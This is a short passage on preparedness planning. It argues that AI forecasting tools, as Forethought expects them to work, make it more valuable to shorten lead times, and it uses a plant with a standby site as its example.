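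Forethought expects AI forecasting tools to help people see new threats coming and prepare for the right ones. If they do, that is a good reason to delay work that can be finished quickly. But a forecast that arrives in month 24 comes 18 months after the plant had to start. Better foresight therefore makes short lead times more valuable. If a standby site cut the plant's remaining lead time from 30 months to 6, its owners could wait for the forecast and still have six months to decide what to make.
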